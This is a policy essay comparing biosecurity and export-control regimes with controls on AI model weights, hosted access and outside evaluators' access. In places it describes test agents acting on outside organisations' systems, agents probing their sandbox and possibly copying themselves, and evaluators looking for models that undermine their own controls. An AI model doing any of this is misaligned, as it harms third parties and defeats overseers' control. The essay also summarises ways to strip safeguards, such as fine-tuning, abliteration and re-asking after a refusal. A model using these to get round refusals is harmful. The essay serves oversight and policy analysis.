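Before one laboratory can send plague bacteria to another, the US authorities must approve the shipment. That rule depends on new holders getting the bacteria from existing ones, in packages that somebody can track. Model weights are different because anyone who can read the file can copy it without removing the original. Hosted access largely avoids this problem, since users receive answers and never the file, although a rival with enough answers can use them to train an imitation.

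Model weights are easier to copy than bacteria. Growing plague bacteria takes days, live cells and some skill, while duplicating a file takes almost no skill and gives a perfect copy. A published file can also reach thousands of people on its first day. The ability to be copied does not by itself make weights unusual, though. A thief can grow a trace of bacteria into a large quantity, and Edward Snowden copied secret NSA files while leaving the originals in place.

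The size of a model's file gives its developer one advantage over a laboratory, where a trace of bacteria can leave unnoticed on a sleeve. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Over a connection that carries one gigabit a second, a thief could copy it out in a little over two hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the model to 10 megabits a second, the theft takes more than nine days, which gives security staff time to notice. But the limit won't stop an employee who can plug in a disk and copy the file directly.

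Counting matters most to select agent laboratories, which keep an inventory of their containers, and to export officials, who check that goods are where the buyer said they would be. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, a free-market think tank's critique of the June 2026 export order, argues that export checks rely on serial numbers, storage inspections and site visits, and that a model offered as a cloud service has nothing comparable.

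Published model weights can't be inventoried as vials of a pathogen can, because nobody knows how many copies exist. Toh and Jain note that public repositories hold millions of models, many of them altered versions of a fairly small number of originals. The contrast is weaker for a hosted model. Users of Fable 5 held no copies of it, but Anthropic could count their accounts and requests. A log of requests can show what each account did with the model, whereas a list of vials shows little about what a scientist did with the contents. Physical inventories can also be incomplete, as the thousands of unrecorded vials at Fort Detrick showed.

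### A stolen vial, a copied file and a stolen login

Suppose three thieves each want to do serious harm. One takes a vial of plague bacteria from a registered laboratory, another copies the weights of a restricted AI model, and the third steals an approved user's login to that model.

| | Vial | Weights file | Login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices | Laboratory staff, at the next stock check; probably nobody if the thief takes only a trace | The developer's security staff, if they spot the transfer, since the original is still there | The developer, if its monitoring flags unusual use, or the login's owner |
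| What the thief still needs | A laboratory, and the skill to grow and spread the bacteria | Powerful chips, and the skill to run a large model | A computer, and a way past any safeguards left on the account |
| Whether anyone can reverse the loss | Sometimes, if police find and destroy every culture before the thief uses one | Almost never, because the thief can hide any number of copies | Future access, yes; answers already given, no |

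The thief who steals a vial still has the most work to do before causing harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a randomised study in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks modelled on parts of the process for making a virus. Access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve beginners' ability to complete the tasks, though it helped them get modestly further. The need for practical skill therefore still seems to offer some protection, at least against beginners, although newer models may help them more.

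Chips are much easier to get than a laboratory. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, downloaded them and tested the model on data-centre chips in the cloud, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Running costs can be low too. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use advertised prices, and a stolen frontier model might cost considerably more to run, but the thief could still rent the equipment by the hour.

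Someone who steals a login can use the model immediately but leaves a record of every request. The developer may be slow to read that record, as the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview suggests. Once it decides to act, however, it can respond faster than any laboratory. According to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply with the June order, and it suspended both models that evening, though for all users. By contrast, investigators needed months to trace the live anthrax that Dugway had shipped.

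### Dangers that testers find late

No catalogue lists the risk group of a new model, so a developer has to measure its danger, and the result depends on who measures it and how. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote and kept private so that models could not have seen the answers in training.

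Z.ai had a reason to present its own model favourably, but neutral testers also get results that vary with the method. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a set of instructions that Z.ai had supplied. AISI found that the same model matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but only the earlier Opus 4.5 on long attacks against simulated networks. If regulators had put Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in different hazard classes, they could not have told from these results which class GLM-5.2 belonged in.

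A more serious problem is that testers can underestimate a model that is already in use. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts, with the fastest costing about $50. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, also succeeded in every run it completed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, had found large improvements, including a rise from 17% to 39% on "Hard" challenges, but the model solved none of the "Elite" ones. Someone who looked only at the Elite results would have missed these improvements.

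The Zero Energy result is also an imprecise measure of danger. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a wrongly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. A real company with an alert security team might have stopped them. However, AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and it did not test what the models could do with a bigger budget or an expert guiding them.

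Biological danger is no easier to grade. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes two early exercises, by OpenAI and RAND, in which using a chatbot as well as the internet gave would-be attackers no statistically significant benefit. But in a 2026 study of biological tasks done on a computer, beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The studies measured different things with different models, so both results may be correct. An official choosing a single hazard class would still need to decide which kind of task mattered more.

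Pathogens aren't always known in advance either, since a new virus such as SARS-CoV-2 is uncatalogued when it appears. Biologists can start with strict precautions and relax them as they learn more, because the samples stay in the laboratory while they do. A developer can do much the same with a hosted model by giving only a few users access at first.

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot tighten access to it later. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), which the research organisation Epoch AI released in late October 2026, describes a test of GLM-5.3, a Z.ai model whose weights were already public. The researchers used the model to study repairs to the Firefox browser that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. It used the repairs to produce working attacks on six unrepaired releases, each triggered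 by a single click, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Anyone who had downloaded GLM-5.3 already had this ability, and no grade an official gave the model afterwards could have removed it.

### Safeguards that the next owner can remove

The select agent rules let a laboratory hold a weakened strain without registering, as long as nobody makes it dangerous again. A developer who publishes a model's weights with safeguards in place similarly relies on nobody removing those safeguards. But making a weakened strain dangerous again takes a laboratory and considerable skill, while removing a model's safeguards can be quick and cheap.

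Researchers showed early on that they could cheaply remove Llama 2's safety training. Toh and Jain list other experiments from that period. In one, fine-tuning on about a hundred examples of bad behaviour was enough to make models comply with harmful requests. Another showed that fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards, so a hospital that adapts a model to its own records could accidentally weaken the model's safeguards.

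Safeguards in newer open models can still be weakened. In its 2026 comparison of open and closed models, AISI says that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. In July 2026 CAISI warned that GLM-5.2 and other open models remain vulnerable to "abliteration", a technique that suppresses the internal processes behind a model's refusals. CAISI did not try this on GLM-5.2, so its warning is an expert judgement. Newer experimental evidence comes from the biological model Evo 2, in which fine-tuning restored a modest ability to handle human viruses, which its developers had left out of the training data.

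Attackers may not need to remove a model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, AISI simply asked again a few times. CAISI and AISI also tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not block attacks.

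A developer that hosts its model can improve the safeguards after release and adjust them for each account, but nobody can tighten them for one suspicious person who has downloaded a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in the company's own jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more kinds of request from accounts that it considers higher risk.

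An official grading a model for open release should therefore assess what it can do without its safeguards. For a hosted model, the official can take safeguards into account, provided that somebody keeps testing them.

### Many honest users and ambiguous requests

The FBI can check the few thousand people who handle select agents, but Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of users. Vetting each of them would be far too expensive, and most want help with everyday tasks such as emails and spreadsheets.

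Open weights have many legitimate users too. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open models, which Revolut says cut its coding costs by 90%. Hugging Face, the site that distributes many open models, used open models to defend itself against an attack in the summer of 2026 because it could not get access to closed models that were capable enough. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone.

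People disagree about whether these benefits extend to the most dangerous abilities. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can help to stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both points could hold for different victims, because a technology company can start using a new defensive tool quickly, while a small hospital may wait months for its supplier to do so.

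The assumption that few people have a legitimate use still holds for some specific capabilities. Very few of Fable's users need instructions for attacking a power grid, so a developer can keep filters on for most users and vet only those who need them removed, roughly as current trusted-access programmes do. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't separate users this way, because a bank and a criminal download the same file.

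Even a vetted minority is harder to manage because dangerous requests to AI are hard to recognise. Export licensing depends on a stated end use, and the select agent rules require extra approval for certain experiments. With AI, the same words can often serve a harmful or a legitimate purpose. CAISI gave its test requests an explicitly malicious purpose because so many hacking tasks are also useful to defenders. GLM-5.2's refusals in that test are therefore weak evidence that it would refuse a real attacker, who would leave the purpose out. According to R Street, the jailbreak that led to the June order consisted essentially of asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws.

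Physical research has the same problem. A microbiologist might breed resistant plague bacteria to find a better antibiotic, and an outsider who saw only her cultures could not tell what she intended. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a case from chemistry in which researchers took an AI model for designing medicines and changed its goal from avoiding toxicity to seeking it. Within hours it had listed tens of thousands of potentially toxic molecules. The older regimes deal with ambiguous work by investigating the person and the project. A developer that hosts its model can do the same and also look for suspicious patterns across months of requests, but the developer of an open model can't see who is using it or what they request.

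### How long until an open model catches up?

An export licence does little good if the buyer can get something equivalent elsewhere, as the encryption controls of the 1990s showed. In May 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimated how soon a substitute for a leading closed model appears. On Epoch AI's index, which combines scores from many tests, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

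The lag may be longer for hacking. AISI put it at 4 to 7 months in the summer of 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) gave a figure at the upper end of AISI's more recent range. It is unclear whether the gap is shrinking overall. AISI's figures suggest that it is for hacking, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026 (*Open-weight models*).

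These estimates may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a four-month lag could be nearer eight. This is possibly because developers tune their models to do well on tests they can see. The paper adds that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because outside companies that host open models do not always run them well. AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

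Even eight months is short by the standards of the older regimes. A first Top Secret clearance took nearly seven months on average in early 2025, so an evaluator who needed one would still be waiting if a comparable open model appeared after four months. Anthropic's two-week target for a decision on its cybersecurity programme would take up only about 12% of a four-month lead.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls. The lag supports their argument if the aim is to keep an ability from other countries permanently. A delay can still be useful, because defenders with early access can fix flaws before attackers find them. The benefit probably differs between fields. A software company can sometimes release a fix in days, while a vaccine takes far longer than four months to develop, test and distribute.

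Controlled stocks of pathogens also have substitutes, since some select agents occur in soil or sick animals, and scientists can build some viruses from published genetic sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* discusses an analysis which claims that current AI models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from DNA bought from a commercial supplier. The select agent list still has some effect when someone builds a virus this way, because the supplier can check the DNA order. But AI can design sequences that work like a dangerous one and look different enough to escape screening, and some laboratories can now make their own DNA with benchtop machines.

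Hacking has no equivalent of the DNA supplier, because an attack program can go from the model to the victim over the internet without a physical step where a third party might ask questions. The spread of open models therefore weakens access controls more in cybersecurity than in biology. But the controls have large gaps in biology too. In a detailed assessment of 57 leading AI tools for biologists, 61.5% of those the assessors considered potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

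Government policy does not yet reflect this. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review arrangement covers certain closed models and, so far, no open ones. So a closed model may go through a government review before release while a slightly older open equivalent goes online without one.

### A hazard that acts

All of the older regimes rest on the assumption that people decide what happens to the hazard. Cybernews reports that in 2026, AI agents under test acted on the systems of organisations that had no part in the test, including Hugging Face. Vetting the testers would not have prevented this, because an honest tester can start an agent that does more than she asked.

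Pathogens also do things that nobody intends, and in one respect they are worse than AI models, because an escaped virus can spread from person to person and nobody can switch it off. But a virus does not look for a way out of the laboratory. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the models received a goal but no method. Help Net Security describes how they formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. A sandbox that would hold an ordinary program may not hold an agent that searches for flaws in it, and its builders can't rely on having thought of every way out.

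A hosted agent depends on the developer's servers, so the developer can stop it by ending the run, unless the agent has already copied itself or left working software somewhere else. Someone who runs downloaded weights has to provide their own sandbox and supervision, and nobody checks whether they have. Rules for insiders may suit agents better than sealed rooms do, because they are already written for the possibility that an approved person will look for a way round the controls.

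### Which rules fail and which change form?

The effect of these differences on a borrowed rule depends mainly on whether the weights are public.

| Rule borrowed from | After publication of the weights | While the developer hosts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen transfers: approve each new holder | Fails, since anyone can pass on a copy | Becomes approval of accounts |
| Laboratory inventories: count stock and report losses | Fails | Becomes a log of requests that somebody must read |
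| Risk groups: grade the hazard before work starts | Must happen before release and ignore safeguards, with no chance of correction | Becomes a provisional grade that later tests can change |
| FBI checks and clearances: vet every user | Fails | Applies only to users who want fewer safeguards or deeper access |
| Export licences: approve the end use | Fails for anyone willing to break the law | Becomes a stated purpose plus monitoring |
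| Biosafety: contain the work | Depends on each holder's own precautions | The developer can isolate an agent and stop it |

The borrowed rules can still work for model weights, even though weights are easy to copy, as long as the developer has not published them. Governments have protected secret files, which are also easy to copy, for decades with mixed success, and a developer can guard unpublished weights in a similar way. Publication defeats the rules because it removes the ability to see what users do and to stop them. A licensing rule could still forbid a developer to publish, but it would have to take effect before the first download.

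Even a well-run access scheme for a hosted model can fail once an equally capable open model exists, because attackers then have no reason to apply and the checks mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules. Anthropic's original AI Safety Levels did not allow a level to be lowered because a competitor had released a model. That rule is a sensible check on developers who make the decision alone, but it is a poor reason to keep a restriction that no longer stops anybody. Someone would have to test the open model carefully to establish whether it was really a substitute.

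## Which features carry over, and how would they treat a researcher who asks for deep access?

The rules that still work for a hosted model matter most to outside researchers, who often want deeper access than any customer. To find out how dangerous a model is, an evaluator needs the same unprotected model that an attacker would want. She may also publish findings that embarrass the company that gave her access.

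### What evaluators need

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) recount earlier arguments for deeper access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study for RUSI. In 2023 Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager split access into functions such as sampling a model's answers, inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it and modifying it. They found little clarity about which functions would help researchers most. The next year Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit, because a tester can try only so many questions, her assumptions shape which ones she tries, and she may misjudge why the model answered as it did. They wanted auditors to see the internals and to know how the developer had trained the model.

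Evaluators also want to start earlier in a model's development. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers, points out that outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company before release, and the risk depends partly on how well the company monitors its own use of the model. Apollo wanted to do this work itself, so it was not neutral, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

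Official rules have not settled how much access is enough. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but it does not define "sufficient".

Developers had already been offering more access. OpenAI gave outside laboratories early versions of GPT-5, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, test their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers.

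### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators got too little access or if companies ignored their findings.

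Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a reprint of a Reuters report. They cannot see customers' data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction.

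METR's team at Anthropic also works in something like a compartment. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see the team's work. Anthropic withholds the architecture from the evaluators because they may also work for its competitors. METR does work for OpenAI, whose *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named it on 16 November as one of four organisations, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

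OpenAI's terms are stricter. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has a six-week pilot that was due to begin in early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce may review selected safety tests and a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about internal-only models.

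*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports a complaint from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of organisations but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge. Judging by the published terms, he is right, though the pilots go well beyond testing the finished product.

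### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

Hurel and colleagues tried to work out what could go wrong when a developer lets evaluators in. They list seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of the methods behind it
- manipulation of the model itself
- jailbreaks
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended.

They treat the use of a model to cause real harm as a possible outcome of these. Their matrix then rates each kind of access against each risk. This is part of it:

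| What the evaluator can reach | Theft | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Internals, to read | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Internals, to change | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | Medium | Low | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

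A "high" rating means an attack would be much harder without this access. "Medium" means the access helps an attacker but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. The ratings do not measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do.

The ratings come from published research, reported incidents and expert opinion. RUSI consulted 39 people, including staff of AI developers, and held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Hurel and colleagues call the results "indicative" and want to replace them with real data from evaluations. Google, which has an interest in how outsiders get access to its models, supported the project, although the study states that the views in it are not necessarily Google's.

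The matrix is a useful checklist, but three gaps make it hard to decide a request with it alone. It puts reading a few activations in the same row as reading the complete weights, so a modest request can appear to carry the same risk of theft as a request for the whole model. It has no row for a model that the developer supplies with its safeguards already off. It also doesn't grade models by capability, which is understandable because the study covers only the most advanced closed models, but a university may want to study a much weaker one.

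Evidence about dishonest evaluators is thin. The study describes only one leak that began with access for outside researchers. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The leak is good evidence of the risk of handing out copies of a model, but it is very little evidence about the risk of giving researchers access on a developer's own servers.

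For each risk except manipulation of the model, the study lists technical, procedural and contractual controls. Against theft, for example, it lists an environment that lets nothing out, logs of each session, security screening and a duty to destroy data afterwards. Developers are responsible for some of these controls alone and share responsibility for the rest with evaluators. The omission of manipulation is odd, because the study describes access that can change a model as the riskiest kind. The closest control it lists is a sandbox for fine-tuning, which appears under jailbreaks.

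### Six features that survive

Biosafety rules grade the procedure as well as the organism, and doing the same for AI fills the matrix's largest gap. A developer would grade the model by what it can do without safeguards, then grade what the researcher wants to do with it. Reading the activations of a weak model and fine-tuning a frontier model would need different precautions, as testing a patient's sample and growing the virus once did. The researcher would need a new assessment if she changed her method.

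Security clearances treat eligibility and need as separate requirements. An evaluator could pass one background check that several developers accept, then explain for each project why it requires a particular model and depth of access. This would spare her repeated vetting without giving her access to every model. The American rule that the need must serve a governmental function should not carry over, since it would exclude most academic research.

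A university or evaluation company could name a responsible official, as laboratories with select agents must. The official would know which staff have access, could stop a project, and would answer to the developer if something went wrong. That person should not be the lead researcher, who has a reason to keep the project going. Hurel and colleagues go further and propose assessing an evaluator's security before it gets any access.

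Because screening cannot reveal what someone will do later, review has to continue after access is granted. Someone should read the logs during the project, and accounts should expire automatically when it ends. Both measures also help when an honest researcher loses her password.

Researchers can work in a secure setting instead of receiving a copy, as in a trusted research environment. OpenAI is giving Transluce's staff devices to use on its premises. Hosted access is a poor substitute for a copy when a researcher needs to repeat an experiment years later, because the developer may have retired the model by then.

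The last feature is a written route for appealing decisions and for lowering a model's grade. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is more recourse than a rejected customer gets, but the committee is still part of the OpenAI organisation. Open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so if an appeal took as long as the delisting of *Brucella*, the model would usually no longer need restricting by the time it was decided. A developer could promise to answer appeals within a few weeks and to review a model's grade whenever a comparable open model appears.

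### Three requests

Suppose a developer applies these six features to three invented requests. The examples show how the features combine, but they are not evidence of how well such a scheme would work.

| Request | Decision | Main reasons | Where two older regimes would disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctoral student wants to read the internal activations of a mid-capability model | Grant for the length of her project, on the developer's servers | The model is not very dangerous, and she wants to read the activations, not change them | A statistical office could approve her. A strict need-to-know rule would refuse, because her thesis serves no governmental function |
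| A British evaluator working in the United States wants a frontier model without its biological safeguards | Grant for six weeks, in a secure setting with a second person present | She cannot measure the model's full ability with the safeguards on, but misuse could be catastrophic | Select agent rules could approve her after an FBI check. Clearance rules would normally refuse because of her citizenship |
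| A Portuguese university team wants the weights of a frontier model | Refuse the copy, and offer hosted access | Nobody can recall the weights if they leak | Export law would probably let the developer send them without a licence. A trusted research environment would not let a copy out |

The student wants to know whether certain patterns in the model's activations predict false answers. The RUSI matrix would rate her request as a high theft risk, but only because it groups activations with weights. The developer could limit how much data she collects, to make it harder to reconstruct parts of the model, and her university would name someone responsible for the project. If she later wanted to alter the activations, she would have to apply again, because altering them carries more risk than reading them. She should not need an FBI check, which would take months and do little for safety, especially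 if a model of similar ability is already free to download.

The evaluator's request is much more dangerous, but she has a stronger need, because she would learn little about the model's knowledge if it refused to answer. She would need a background check, relevant expertise and an employer with good security. Her transcripts would stay on the developer's servers, and she would take out only scores and a report that both sides had checked for dangerous details. If she found that the model gave serious help with a weapon, she would have to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours, as Hurel and colleagues recommend. Her permission to question the model would not cover fine-tuning it.

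Her treatment would also depend on which regime the developer copied. A clearance investigation would normally count her British nationality against her, but the FBI check would not, and neither depends on how well she tests models.

The Portuguese team has a sensible reason for wanting the weights, because it wants to adapt the model to hospital records that it is not allowed to send abroad, and hosted access would not work. The developer should still refuse, because one careless researcher could make the model public for good, as happened with LLaMA. It should also refuse a team in Ohio making the same request, since the danger comes from handing over a copy, whatever the team's nationality. The Portuguese team could use a weaker open model, but its results might not hold for the one it wanted to study. That is a loss to science, and the team should be able to reopen the case once an open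 model catches up.

Export law is surprisingly permissive here. Unpublished weights no longer have their own entry on the control list, so a developer could probably send them to a Portuguese university as it would send ordinary software. A statistical office, by contrast, would refuse to hand over its most detailed records even to a trusted local professor.

### Do the tiers favour established institutions?

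A scheme like this one suits METR better than a lone researcher with a good idea, who has no security team and nobody to act as the responsible official. The biosecurity specialists who advised the Nuclear Threat Initiative had the same worry about universities in poorer countries. Tiers could also silence critics, because developers choose who examines them. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, for instance, is in the lowest of Anthropic's three evaluator tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. An organisation that hopes to be invited next year may soften its report without being asked.

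One reply is to make the requirements depend on the request, so that researchers who need only shallow access, or a weaker model, face few checks. A lone researcher who needs more could work through a larger institution or a shared secure facility. This would help people with little money, though it would also give the institution a say in whose research goes ahead.

Developers can also protect an evaluator's right to publish, whatever depth of access they grant. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions. Transluce will publish a record of the access it requested and what OpenAI declined. These terms make it harder to hide a bad result. But OpenAI can still remove the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers would have to trust Apollo without seeing that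 evidence. Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it another way.

Critics whom no developer invites can still test public models, as long as the company does not ban or sue them for it. Hurel and colleagues recommend contract terms that include legal protection for good-faith research. That protection would help a researcher looking for jailbreaks through an ordinary account, but it would not give her deeper access.

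RUSI's June commentary objects less to the tiers than to the lack of accountability for them. Its questions are who sets the tiers, by what published criteria, and what a rejected applicant can do. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that banks do not choose their examiners.

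European law comes closer to the banking arrangement. A published statute lets the EU's AI Office require access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to be open with the office because it is a regulator. The office could also favour well-known institutions when choosing experts. But it could appoint a critic whom the developer would never have invited, which none of the voluntary schemes can do.
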